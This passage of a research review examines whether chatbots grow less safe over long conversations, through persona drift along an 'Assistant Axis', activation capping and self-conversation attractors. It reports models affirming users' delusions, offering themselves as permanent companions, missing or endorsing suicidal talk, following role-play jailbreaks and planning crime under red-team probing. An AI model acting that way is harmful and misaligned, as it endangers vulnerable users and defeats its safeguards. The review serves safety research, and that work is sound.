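| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a large effect on the chatbot's next reply that nearly disappears within a few replies. The chatbot's own earlier messages affect its replies less at first, but their effect lasts longer and adds up to much more. This supports Anthropic's explanation that a language model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Mehta and colleagues' statistical model fitted the data much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user, which counts against the idea that chatbots only echoed what users already believed.

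It doesn't rule that idea out, because the method shows only that one thing helps to predict another. A hidden cause could produce the same pattern, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, if a user spends an hour on a theory of time travel and then asks for a dinner recipe, delusional messages from both sides will cluster in that hour because of the topic, and the chatbot will seem to be influencing itself. The annotator's use of the three preceding messages could add to the clustering.

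Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show that conversation length itself matters. The influence of a single chatbot message falls to about 6% after ten more replies. The model has no term for conversation length, so the same recent messages give the same prediction at turn 20 and at turn 2,000. On this account, a long spiral is a short loop that keeps renewing, and a chatbot that broke the loop for several replies would remove most of its own contribution. Mehta and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply. They also warn that training models to be more self-consistent could make them stick to their errors. Persona-stability training would have to make a chatbot consistent with its assistant persona even when its last forty replies were not.

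### A week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's Claude website. A Claude model rated each conversation for signs that it could lead users to believe something false, make moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe risk of false beliefs, a category that includes confirming a delusion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%).

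The main results don't include rates by conversation length, but most conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs got worse as they went on. Typically the user sought validation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. In the other two groups, where users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions, the risk mostly stayed level. Selection probably doesn't fully explain the escalation. Some is expected among conversations chosen because they went badly, but the researchers chose all three groups that way and only one mostly escalated. The finding is coarse because it comes from a model's coding of summaries of groups of conversations, with no turn-by-turn scores.

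Two other results bear on whether length causes the bad replies. Conversations carried one of these risks more often when the user seemed more vulnerable. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risk. People may stay longer in a chat that tells them what they want to hear, in which case the bad replies make the conversation longer.

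A simple comparison of long and short chats would also mix different uses. Software development made up about 40% of Claude conversations and had a risk rate below 1%, compared with about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If coding sessions tend to run long, they could hide a real decline in safety in personal conversations.

### Does length cause harm, or does crisis cause length?

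A chatbot can seem to get worse over long conversations when only the mix of users has changed. Suppose that, at every turn, it gives a bad reply to 10% of messages from people in crisis and 1% of messages from everyone else. If people in crisis make up 5% of users at turn 5, the overall failure rate is 1.45%. If most other users have left by turn 200 and half of those remaining are in crisis, the rate is 5.5%, almost four times as high.

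One remedy is to compare turn 5 with turn 200 only among chats that reached turn 200. This accounts for users who leave early, but not for users whose messages become more severe as the chat goes on, so researchers would also need to compare replies to messages of similar severity from early and late in chats. If late replies were still worse, the earlier conversation would be the likely cause.

Replaying real logs gives stronger evidence because it holds the person and the message fixed. *DelusionEval* did this and found that newer models were less likely to discourage self-harm when earlier messages were restored. Differences in who stays in a long chat can't explain that result, so at least part of the decline in such chats is real. However, the restored messages were full of delusion and distress, so the test can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of their number.

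Replays can't show how the replies affected the person. Deliberately exposing people to harmful replies would be unethical, as Mehta and colleagues point out, but a developer could give a safeguard to randomly chosen users earlier than to others. It could, for example, restart some of their long chats with only a short factual summary of the earlier conversation. If those users then got safer replies to similar messages, the accumulated context had been making the replies less safe. If the replies were no safer and those users went on to have equally long and troubled chats, the crisis was probably making the chats long. Giving a less agreeable model to randomly chosen users would show whether agreement keeps people chatting.

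It would also help to know when users' problems began. Neither study of the 19 users had diagnoses or medical outcomes. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about how their spirals developed, but people may misremember the order of events in the weeks before a crisis. Dated health records linked to chat logs would be better evidence, if users agreed to share both.

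Developers have the conversations needed for most of this work. But OpenAI's estimates from live traffic didn't separate long chats from short ones, and an earlier Anthropic study of emotional conversations left out delusions and extreme use. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage through its privacy-preserving analysis tool, and it hopes to expand the programme. An outside team with such access could request failure rates at each turn, split by topic and by how distressed the user was at the start.

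## Measurements of the persona inside the model

A transcript alone can't show whether a chatbot has slipped into another character or is only repeating the pattern of its earlier replies. Lu and colleagues looked for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Their January 2026 work is the main evidence that drift from the assistant persona leads to unsafe replies.

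### How the Assistant Axis is built

A language model processes text in several dozen layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties. For example, moving a point along one of them makes the model more likely to refuse a request.

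Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Three open-weight models played each one: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (27B means 27 billion parameters). Each model answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 replies for each role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a jester and an editor should answer differently. The researchers discarded replies in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to represent each role as a single point. They did the same for the model's default behaviour, using neutral instructions or none.

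The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average of the role points)

Suppose the activations were only two numbers instead of thousands, and the default assistant averaged (6, 2) while the roles averaged (3, 6). Subtracting gives (3, −4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, −0.8). The position of any activations h along this direction, written ⟨h, v⟩, comes from multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding the results. The assistant's position is 6 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 2, and the average role's is 3 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.8 = −3. A higher position means the model is more like its default assistant.

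Subtracting two averages always produces some direction, so the existence of an axis proves little. A separate calculation on the roles alone gave better evidence. It found the direction along which the roles differed most, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts, hermits and bohemians at the other. The order was very similar in all three models. The default assistant was not included in that calculation, but it fell almost at the edge of the range, next to the consultants. A model's characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant. Activations also encode other things, though, and in ordinary chats the main directions of difference between roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.

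To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added multiples of v to the activations while the models ran, a technique called steering. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose.

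They also steered the base versions of Gemma and a related Llama model, which had never been trained to be assistants. Steering towards the assistant end made these models describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. Both models also mentioned agreeable traits, such as being friendly and kind, more often. That makes it doubtful that the axis can detect sycophancy, because a warm helper who agrees too readily might still be close to the assistant end.

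### Drift in four kinds of conversation

To measure persona drift, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each kind, they wrote five user descriptions and had a language model produce 20 topics per description, giving 100 conversations. One user was a perfectionist graduate student who writes to a chatbot late at night, when the therapist isn't available. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 took turns as the simulated user, and the tested model had no system prompt. Conversations ran for up to 15 turns, and the researchers averaged the model's position on the axis at each turn.

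During coding and writing conversations, the models mostly stayed near the assistant end. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, with some variation. Llama moved furthest in discussions of AI, and Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users had asked for particular creative voices.

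In a repeat of the analysis that calculated the direction from the roles alone, the model often moved lower along that direction during therapy and philosophy conversations, or started lower. A lower start reflects the subject of the conversation rather than its length, so the term "drift", which suggests steady movement, describes only part of what happened.

The simulated users may also have exaggerated the effect. The stated purpose in their instructions was "evoking interesting persona behavior in your conversation partner". A simulated philosopher with that aim will probably press a chatbot about its inner life harder than most real users do. However, the coding conversations used the same instructions and stayed stable.

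### From position to harmful replies

Lu and colleagues used very short conversations to test whether moving away from the assistant end makes harm more likely. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, and recorded the model's position in each opening reply. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Models gave harmful replies more often when their opening reply was further from the assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. When the opening reply was near the assistant end, the next reply was very rarely harmful.

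A correlation of that size accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation, so most of it comes from other sources. One is the character, since demons helped with harmful requests more often than angels did, though both were about equally far from the assistant. The instruction to be a demon was also still in the context when the harmful request arrived, so it may have affected the reply directly as well as by changing the model's position.

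The conversations were also only two turns long. An explicit instruction caused the drift, and the requests came from people who wanted something illegal. These conversations don't closely resemble ones in which a chatbot gradually becomes a lonely person's only confidant. The evidence for that situation consists of three case studies with simulated users.

In one conversation, a user talks to Qwen about AI consciousness. Qwen hedges at first, but the user keeps insisting that something more is happening. When the user mentions that relatives are worried, Qwen replies, "You're not losing touch with reality." It later calls the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. In the second, a user tells Qwen about a trauma and withdraws from other people. Qwen offers itself as a permanent companion and misses a possible reference to suicide. In the third, a user becomes attached to Llama and finally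 writes about wanting to leave the world behind. Llama endorses the idea as an escape from suffering. In all three, the model's position on the axis fell as the replies got worse.

These cases don't establish that the drift came before the harmful replies. The researchers calculated the position in each conversation by averaging over the tokens of the reply itself. A reply that promises eternal companionship will look unlike an assistant because of what it says, so the low position may only reflect the harmful text. Showing that drift comes earlier would require measuring the position before the model begins its reply. The two-turn experiment measures it earlier, but in a different kind of conversation.

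### Activation capping

A stronger test is to hold the persona in place and see whether the replies improve. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which changes activations according to the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest position allowed. Despite the name, the rule sets a floor. Take v = (0.6, −0.8) from the example above and set τ = 2, the assistant's average position.

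- If h = (6, 1), its position is 3.6 − 0.8 = 2.8. That is above the floor, so the minimum of 0.8 and 0 is 0, and h stays the same.
- If h = (3, 1), its position is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. The minimum of −1 and 0 is −1, so the rule adds v once and h becomes (3.6, 0.2). Its new position is 2.16 − 0.16 = 2, exactly at the floor.

The rule changes only the component of h along v, so the model should keep most of what it has computed about the subject. The rule works as intended only if v has length one. If v were twice as long, the correction would overshoot.

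Lu and colleagues had to apply the rule at several layers at once. The best settings used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle to late part of the model. They set the floor at about the assistant's average position, so a good share of ordinary assistant activations must lie below it, and the rule will adjust them. Anthropic, however, describes capping as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations leave their normal range.

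The main trial used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character and then make a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Without steering, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 88% of the time across the three models. If those rates also apply here, about a quarter to a third of attempts would still succeed after a 60% reduction. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings by their results on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen settings look better than they are.

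They then replayed the three case studies with capping on and the user's messages unchanged. Qwen no longer endorsed the theory about AI consciousness, and it encouraged the isolated user to connect with other people. Llama's reply identified the talk of leaving the world as a sign of serious distress. The conversations were as long as before and only the activations differed, which is the comparison needed to test the causal premise.

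The replays are good evidence that holding a model near the assistant end can help. They are weaker evidence that drift caused the original failures, because capping might make a model more guarded in general, which would also have improved these replies. Lu and colleagues replayed only three conversations and used them to confirm their choice of settings, so the replays weren't a fully separate test. The users' messages were also fixed, although a real person might have responded differently to a more cautious answer.

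### The latest message matters more than the number of turns

Lu and colleagues found that user messages predict the position of the model's next reply much better than they predict how far that position has moved since the previous reply. This complicates the idea that models drift as conversations grow. The researchers converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used them to predict both quantities. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change (R² of 0.10).

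Writing p(t) for the model's position in reply t and m(t) for the user message before it helps to show what this means. If every message pushed the model from wherever it already was, then

p(t) = p(t−1) + g(m(t)) + noise

Small pushes would add up over a long conversation, and the latest message would predict the change well. It didn't. Suppose instead that each message sets the position afresh:

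p(t) = f(m(t)) + noise

The change in position is then f(m(t)) − f(m(t−1)), plus the noise from both replies. Neighbouring messages are usually alike, so those two terms largely cancel, and most of what remains is noise that no message could predict. If messages account for 65% of the variation in position, the effects of neighbouring messages have a correlation of 0.55, and the noise is independent from one reply to the next, the expected R² for the change is 0.10. A model with no momentum would therefore produce figures very close to the reported ones.

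On this account, a model moves away from the assistant end in a therapy-like chat because the messages are personal, and it would move back if the user asked how to fix a tap. Lu and colleagues saw something similar in another case study. When a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider-trading information, Qwen moved far from the assistant end and gave unethical advice. The user then asked several ordinary questions about researching investments, and Qwen returned to the normal range. The longer conversation had made Qwen safer in this case, and when the user next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the attempts.

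Models moved away from the assistant end when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed them to reflect on themselves or describe their experiences, or asked for a particular authorial voice. They stayed near the assistant end when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. A person in distress sends many emotionally vulnerable messages from the start, so the model could be far from its assistant persona by the second reply. Restarting the chat would then do little good, and training on long conversations would help only if they included the kinds of message that move models away.

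The regression shows that message content is closely tied to position, but it has an important weakness in that it can't fully separate the latest message from the conversation before it. The analysis apparently pooled all four kinds of conversation, and a message such as "My advisor's comments kept me up again" is enough to identify which kind it comes from. It therefore also carries information about what the user and the model wrote earlier. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on the conversation so far.

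### Evidence that earlier messages matter

A better test keeps the final message the same and changes the conversation before it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions both in an empty chat and after scripted conversations in which the model discussed its own consciousness or the spiritual power of chakras. The table shows the share of factual answers.

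| Questions about | Empty chat | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What the model is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The final questions were identical, so the earlier conversation caused the difference in answers. Accuracy barely changed on general knowledge but collapsed on the topic of the conversation. Inside the model, a direction that had separated true answers from false ones also reversed for questions on that topic. The reversal was much weaker after science-fiction stories, which the model could treat as fiction. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to the part it was playing,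 which is close to the idea of a persona. Their results also suggest the part can change within a turn or two.

*ContextEcho* tried to separate the effect of a conversation's content from the effect of its length. It placed the same short questions, such as which programming language the model likes best, after real coding sessions and after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and turns. Replies were scored from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant). Across 57 sessions, replies from Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.17 points lower after real sessions than after filler. Unrelated sessions had almost the same effect as the model's actual history.

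The gap was already there at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly over the thousands of steps that followed in a session. Length may still have had an effect. The gap was 0.68 points compared with an empty context, but only 0.20 compared with one kind of filler. If those figures are comparable, the filler itself lowered the score by almost half a point. This is one of the few hints about what length does without meaningful content, although mock Latin is a poor substitute for harmless conversation. *ContextEcho* also measured style and expressed preferences, and a change in these, such as a chatbot saying it loves Python, isn't in itself harmful.

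A long conversation history can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on reasoning tasks. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models in dialogues of up to 100 turns. The models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns, but only about 10% after turn 20. In dialogues where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% when a verified summary replaced it. Harder questions can't explain that difference, and a change of persona seems unlikely to. Safety might decline in the same way, especially when a good reply depends on something the user wrote much earlier, but the study didn't test this.

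Safety also kept falling in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* while the simulated users' messages became milder. A chatbot's replies may become less safe even while its position on the axis stays close to its assistant persona. Testing this would require measuring both the chatbot's position on the axis and its safe-response rate throughout a long conversation, which none of these studies did.

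### Restoring the position without restoring the behaviour

Two later results suggest that controlling the axis doesn't always control what a model does. *ContextEcho* tested steering on Qwen 3 32B, one of the models on which Lu and colleagues developed capping. After a coding session, Qwen had moved away from the assistant end of the axis. Steering moved it back, but its replies didn't sound any more like an assistant's, and their score fell by 0.24 points. However, the experiment steered only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had found that useful effects required several.

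*Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, avoids that objection because it used Lu and colleagues' released capping settings for Qwen 3 32B. Four versions of the model, each fine-tuned on a different account of its social world, had all moved away from the assistant end, and the version trained on an antisocial world had moved furthest. Capping the drift did not change how strongly the models endorsed the world they had been trained on, so the drift evidently did not sustain the belief. Capping might also fail to change a delusion that a chatbot has accepted from a user over many turns, although beliefs from fine-tuning and from conversation could respond differently.

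The axis may also mean something different late in a conversation. Lu and colleagues calculated it from answers to single questions. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering a model along a fixed direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They didn't test the Assistant Axis, and capping kept working throughout the case studies. Still, a developer who wanted to use the axis as a safeguard would have to check that it still works after hundreds of turns.

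The Assistant Axis is only indirectly related to refusal. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports similarities of −0.118 in a Llama model and −0.060 in a Qwen model between the Assistant Axis and the direction that governs refusal. Steering towards the assistant end therefore hardly changes the refusal signal at the layer where the directions were compared, though it could affect later layers. This fits Lu and colleagues' observation that steered models seldom refused a harmful request outright, and more often engaged with the topic and gave a harmless answer.

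### Other models and languages

Work on other models partly supports these findings. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that a set of personas differed mainly in whether they were harmful or harmless, with the default assistant near the harmless group. The harmful personas varied more among themselves than the harmless ones did, which could help explain why a single measure of distance can't distinguish an angel from a demon.

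In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke activations down into thousands of smaller features. They studied Gemma 3 4B and checked their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. Both models had features that were active during immersion in a role or a story. When users expressed strong emotions, the same features sometimes became active in the default assistant, which then behaved in a bizarre, theatrical way. The researchers regard this as a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. Gemma entered the state immediately, while Llama moved into it over several turns. Whether drift is gradual may therefore depend on the model, and a test of only the first reply would catch the problem in Gemma but miss it in Llama.

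They also found that a model playing a role kept many of the features associated with the assistant, so moving away from the assistant end is not a complete switch to a different persona. A drifted chatbot may keep much of what it learned in training, which could be why Qwen recovered after a few ordinary questions.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built a separate assistant direction for each language and compared it with the English Assistant Axis. The average similarity was 0.725 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.604 for those with little. A monitor calibrated on English would probably be less accurate for chats in languages with little training text.

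Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of roles is incomplete, that language models played the users and judged the replies, and that parts of the assistant persona may not lie along any straight direction. They also don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to answer someone at risk. None of their three models was among the most capable at the time, and none used step-by-step reasoning (Qwen can, but they switched it off). They call for repeating the work on frontier and reasoning models.

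Outsiders can't measure activations in ChatGPT or Claude, because that requires access to the model itself. For such models, *ContextEcho* offers behavioural evidence instead. Some reasoning models drifted strongly and others weakly, and the same was true of non-reasoning models. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted more than any other model (1.20 points on the three-point scale), Claude Fable 5.1 drifted only a little (0.16), and GPT-6 hardly at all (0.01), though GPT-6 had been tested at fewer points. These scores depend heavily on which language model judges the responses. Averaged over five judges, the drift across the 57 sessions shrank from 0.17 points to 0.04. Newer or more capable models are evidently not always steadier, but these scores don't measure how a model would treat someone in distress.

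## Themes that models reach when they talk to each other

Outsiders can study attractor states more easily than activations, because they can connect two copies of a chat model and read what the copies write. The best-known attractors come from these self-conversations.

A researcher gives two copies of one model an instruction with no task, such as "You have complete freedom", and passes each copy's reply to the other as the next message. After a fixed number of turns, the researcher counts words or has another model label the topics. For each copy, this resembles a chat with an articulate, appreciative user who never gives it a task.

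People had already deliberately drawn mystical language out of Claude. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) examined two such conversations. In one, Claude called itself "the Maitreya-Claude, bodhisattva of the digital aeon" (Maitreya is the future Buddha). Many of the prompts were designed to elicit such answers, so the conversations show that Claude could write this way, but not that it would do so without encouragement.

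### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when it ran the experiment on Claude Opus 4, the two copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence in 90% to 100% of conversations. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

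The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations of 30 turns, an average of 96 times in each. The emoji averages are less representative of a typical conversation. The spiral emoji, for example, averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish described how little it took to produce the pattern. According to Bowman, copies of Claude could talk about any topic, reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude and then become blissful. In very long runs, the excitement gave way to calm, with many blank turns and perhaps a single candle emoji. Bowman also wrote prompts to elicit the dark prophecies that people had published from other Claude conversations, but got almost none.

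When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the stage of spiritual bliss. That stage therefore seems to depend partly on having to continue when neither side has anything left to say. A chatbot that must answer every user message is in a similar position.

Anthropic also saw the pattern when Opus 4 had work to do, in automated behavioural tests that gave it a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The model reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these tests. In one example, where an automated auditor was trying to bring out dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning a criminal network with hidden servers and cryptocurrency laundering. Later it wrote about the beauty of understanding the system, and it ended with fragments of Buddhist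 verse.

In that example, the dangerous text came while Claude was still on task, before the conversation drifted into harmless themes. A monitor for off-task themes would have flagged only the harmless part, as in Dana's invented conversation. Anthropic did not report how often the other tests followed the same order.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, using variations on the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table gives the most common topic and, where Anthropic reported one, the share of conversations that ended in a particular way.

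| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Exchanges of single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performance in the exchange (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

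Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Anthropic found no spiritual bliss in any model from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations averaged 1,306 emoji for Opus 4.1, 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview.

The topic changed less than these labels suggest, because Mythos Preview's uncertainty was mostly about its own experience. It typically opened by asking the other copy how it felt and requesting an unrehearsed answer, while Opus 4 had asked what kind of consciousness or experience the other copy had. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of unofficial notes on the card, estimates from Anthropic's chart that introspection was the main topic in roughly another 30% of Mythos Preview's conversations. If so, about four-fifths of its conversations were still mainly about a model examining itself. The tone changed more clearly,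 from rapture to doubt, and the text stayed coherent more often.

Results also depend on how researchers count. In the same notes, consciousness is the main topic in only about 35% of Opus 4's conversations, although Anthropic had reported 90% to 100% for that model a year earlier. The earlier figure included every conversation that explored consciousness or the models' own existence, not just those that consciousness dominated. It would therefore be misleading to say that the theme fell from over 90% to under 5%.

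The endings are also hard to compare across years, because Anthropic described emoji exchanges and silence as part of the bliss pattern in 2025 but counted most of them separately in 2026. Opus 4.6 may end conversations much as Opus 4 did, but with wave and thumbs-up emojis instead of stars. In its account of these tests, Anthropic doesn't give a cause for the change, so it may not have come from training against the themes.

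Later cards seem to have dropped the experiment. The contents pages of Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026, and Fable 5.1, published in September, list no test of open-ended self-conversation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's long review of the Claude Fable 5.2 card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has no heading for such a test either, although he concentrated on what was new. The April figures therefore appear to be the latest that Anthropic has published.

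### Models from other developers

Models other than Claude also reach spiritual bliss. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, the last two of the judge's six phases are spiritual or meditative convergence and symbolic compression. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached these two phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in earlier phases.

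The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's report that bliss disappeared with the 4.5 generation. Different definitions may explain the conflict, because a terse exchange of symbols could count as symbolic compression in one study and as an emoji exchange in the other. Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge in the first study. Applying both sets of labels to the same transcripts could settle the disagreement. Until then, the disappearance holds only under Anthropic's definition.

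According to the Alignment Forum post, GPT-5.2 tends to return to frameworks and procedures, so mysticism is probably not the natural end point of every chat model.

Ko and Geiping tested more generally whether each model has its own end point. They had two copies of a model debate 20 controversial policy topics for 20 turns each, converted each reply into an embedding, and compared the final replies of different models. In repeated debates, the same model's final replies tended to fall in the same region of the embedding space. Different models' final replies still fell in different regions when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing sides. Because these were policy debates, the results don't show where free conversation leads.

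Their numerical measure of separation is weaker evidence than it looks. For model A and its nearest neighbour B, it is

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

where d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final replies and B's, and W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own centre. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate, and the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the numerator always equals W(A) + W(B) plus the squared distance between the two centres. The score therefore can't fall below 1, and two models with identical final replies would score 2. The repeated runs are better evidence.

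When different models were paired, some influenced their partners much more than others did. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This fits Anthropic's finding that Haiku 4.5's self-conversations are most often about the conversation itself. The pairings also suggest that an attractor depends on the partner as well as the model, so a self-conversation is a poor guide to how the model will behave with a person.

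### Explanations of the pattern

The most common explanation is that a small bias grows through repetition. Scott Alexander argues this in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on Astral Codex Ten, using the example of people who repeatedly asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image. Slight biases in each copy added up until the result was a caricature. Alexander thinks Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, so Claude plays a character who is "kind of a hippie". That character's interest in consciousness would be undetectable in an answer about flatworm genetics, but two copies of Claude talking to each other would keep building on it.

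A simple model shows why the partner matters. Let x(t) be the amount of spiritual content at turn t, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + b

where b is the small amount that each reply adds and a is the share of the existing content that carries over. If b is 0.1 and everything carries over (a = 1), x rises from 0 to 3 in 30 turns. If half the content drops out at each turn because someone keeps asking about flatworms (a = 0.5), x never exceeds 0.2. The model has the same bias in both cases.

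Bowman found Alexander's account about right. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that if each copy exaggerates the other's tone, the conversation should become ever more manic, yet it eventually calms down. Fish pointed to the same problem earlier in the sequence, where amplification should produce ever deeper philosophy, but the conversation turns ecstatic instead. He was also surprised that this one tendency prevailed so consistently over all the others. Alexander's bias account explains why some theme grows, but not why this one does or why it changes form.

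*The Void*, a 2025 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist that linked persona drift to attractors, starts from the idea that the assistant character is underspecified, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from human writing and from training. This could explain why two copies of a model turn to the question of what they are when they have no user to help. It also fits the mystical prose that models produced when Lu and colleagues steered them far from the assistant persona.

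An informal test of Mythos Preview suggests that escalation doesn't require a second model. A user repeatedly sent only the word "hi". After about seven confused turns, the model usually settled on a form of entertainment, such as a serial story, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Its replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji, much like the end of a self-conversation. The user had contributed no ideas for the model to reflect back, so it was probably building on its own earlier replies. Anthropic gives the same explanation for why chatbots have difficulty changing direction with users.

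Models may also steer towards bliss because they prefer it. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, the model said they showed joyous states that might be a form of wellbeing, if it had experiences. But this later description doesn't show that a preference guided the conversations, and the copies that could leave the conversation did so before reaching bliss.

No controlled experiment has tested any of these explanations. Bowman noted that successive Claude models differ in both pre-training and fine-tuning, so comparisons between them can't isolate a cause. A better experiment would start from one base model and vary only the training for warmth or curiosity.

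### What harmful user conversations have in common with self-conversations

The clearest similarity is escalating affirmation. Two copies of Opus 4 praise and then extend each other's insights, much as Claude and its users did in the belief-distorting conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

The same vocabulary appears in some delusion cases, including those of the 19 people whose logs the Stanford researchers analysed. That doesn't establish that the delusions and the conversations between models have the same cause, because people have written a great deal about spiritual awakening, and any model could draw on that writing when a user raises the subject. Some of the most serious cases, including Adam Raine's, hardly seem to involve spiritual awakening.

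The most important difference is that no person is at risk in a self-conversation. "All becomes one" does no harm when one copy of Claude writes it to another, but it could be dangerous as a reply to someone who hasn't slept for three days and believes they have been chosen. A judge can't sensibly calculate a safe-response rate when no reply could endanger anyone. Self-conversations also contain no harmful requests, so they don't test whether a model's refusals weaken over time.

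Ordinary users constantly bring a conversation back to a task, which nobody does when a model talks to itself. A few ordinary questions were enough to bring Qwen back in the insider-trading conversation. Such interruptions may help explain why the theme was rare in real use. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing of Opus 4 for signs of extreme happiness in the model's replies and flagged 1,787. One cluster, 3.87% of these, consisted of excited exchanges about consciousness and the nature of reality. That is about 69 conversations, or one in 3,600 of those screened, although the screen would have missed calmer discussions. Anthropic was studying the model's welfare, so these figures don't show whether the users came to any harm.

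A user with a delusion may behave more like the second copy, accepting the chatbot's grand claims, escalating them and rarely asking about anything else. The growth in the simple model above could therefore happen in a real conversation. But the user also mentions things that no copy of Claude would, such as stopping medication or cutting off relatives. Safety depends on whether the chatbot recognises the danger in those remarks, which a self-conversation never tests.

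### Comparing the same models on both

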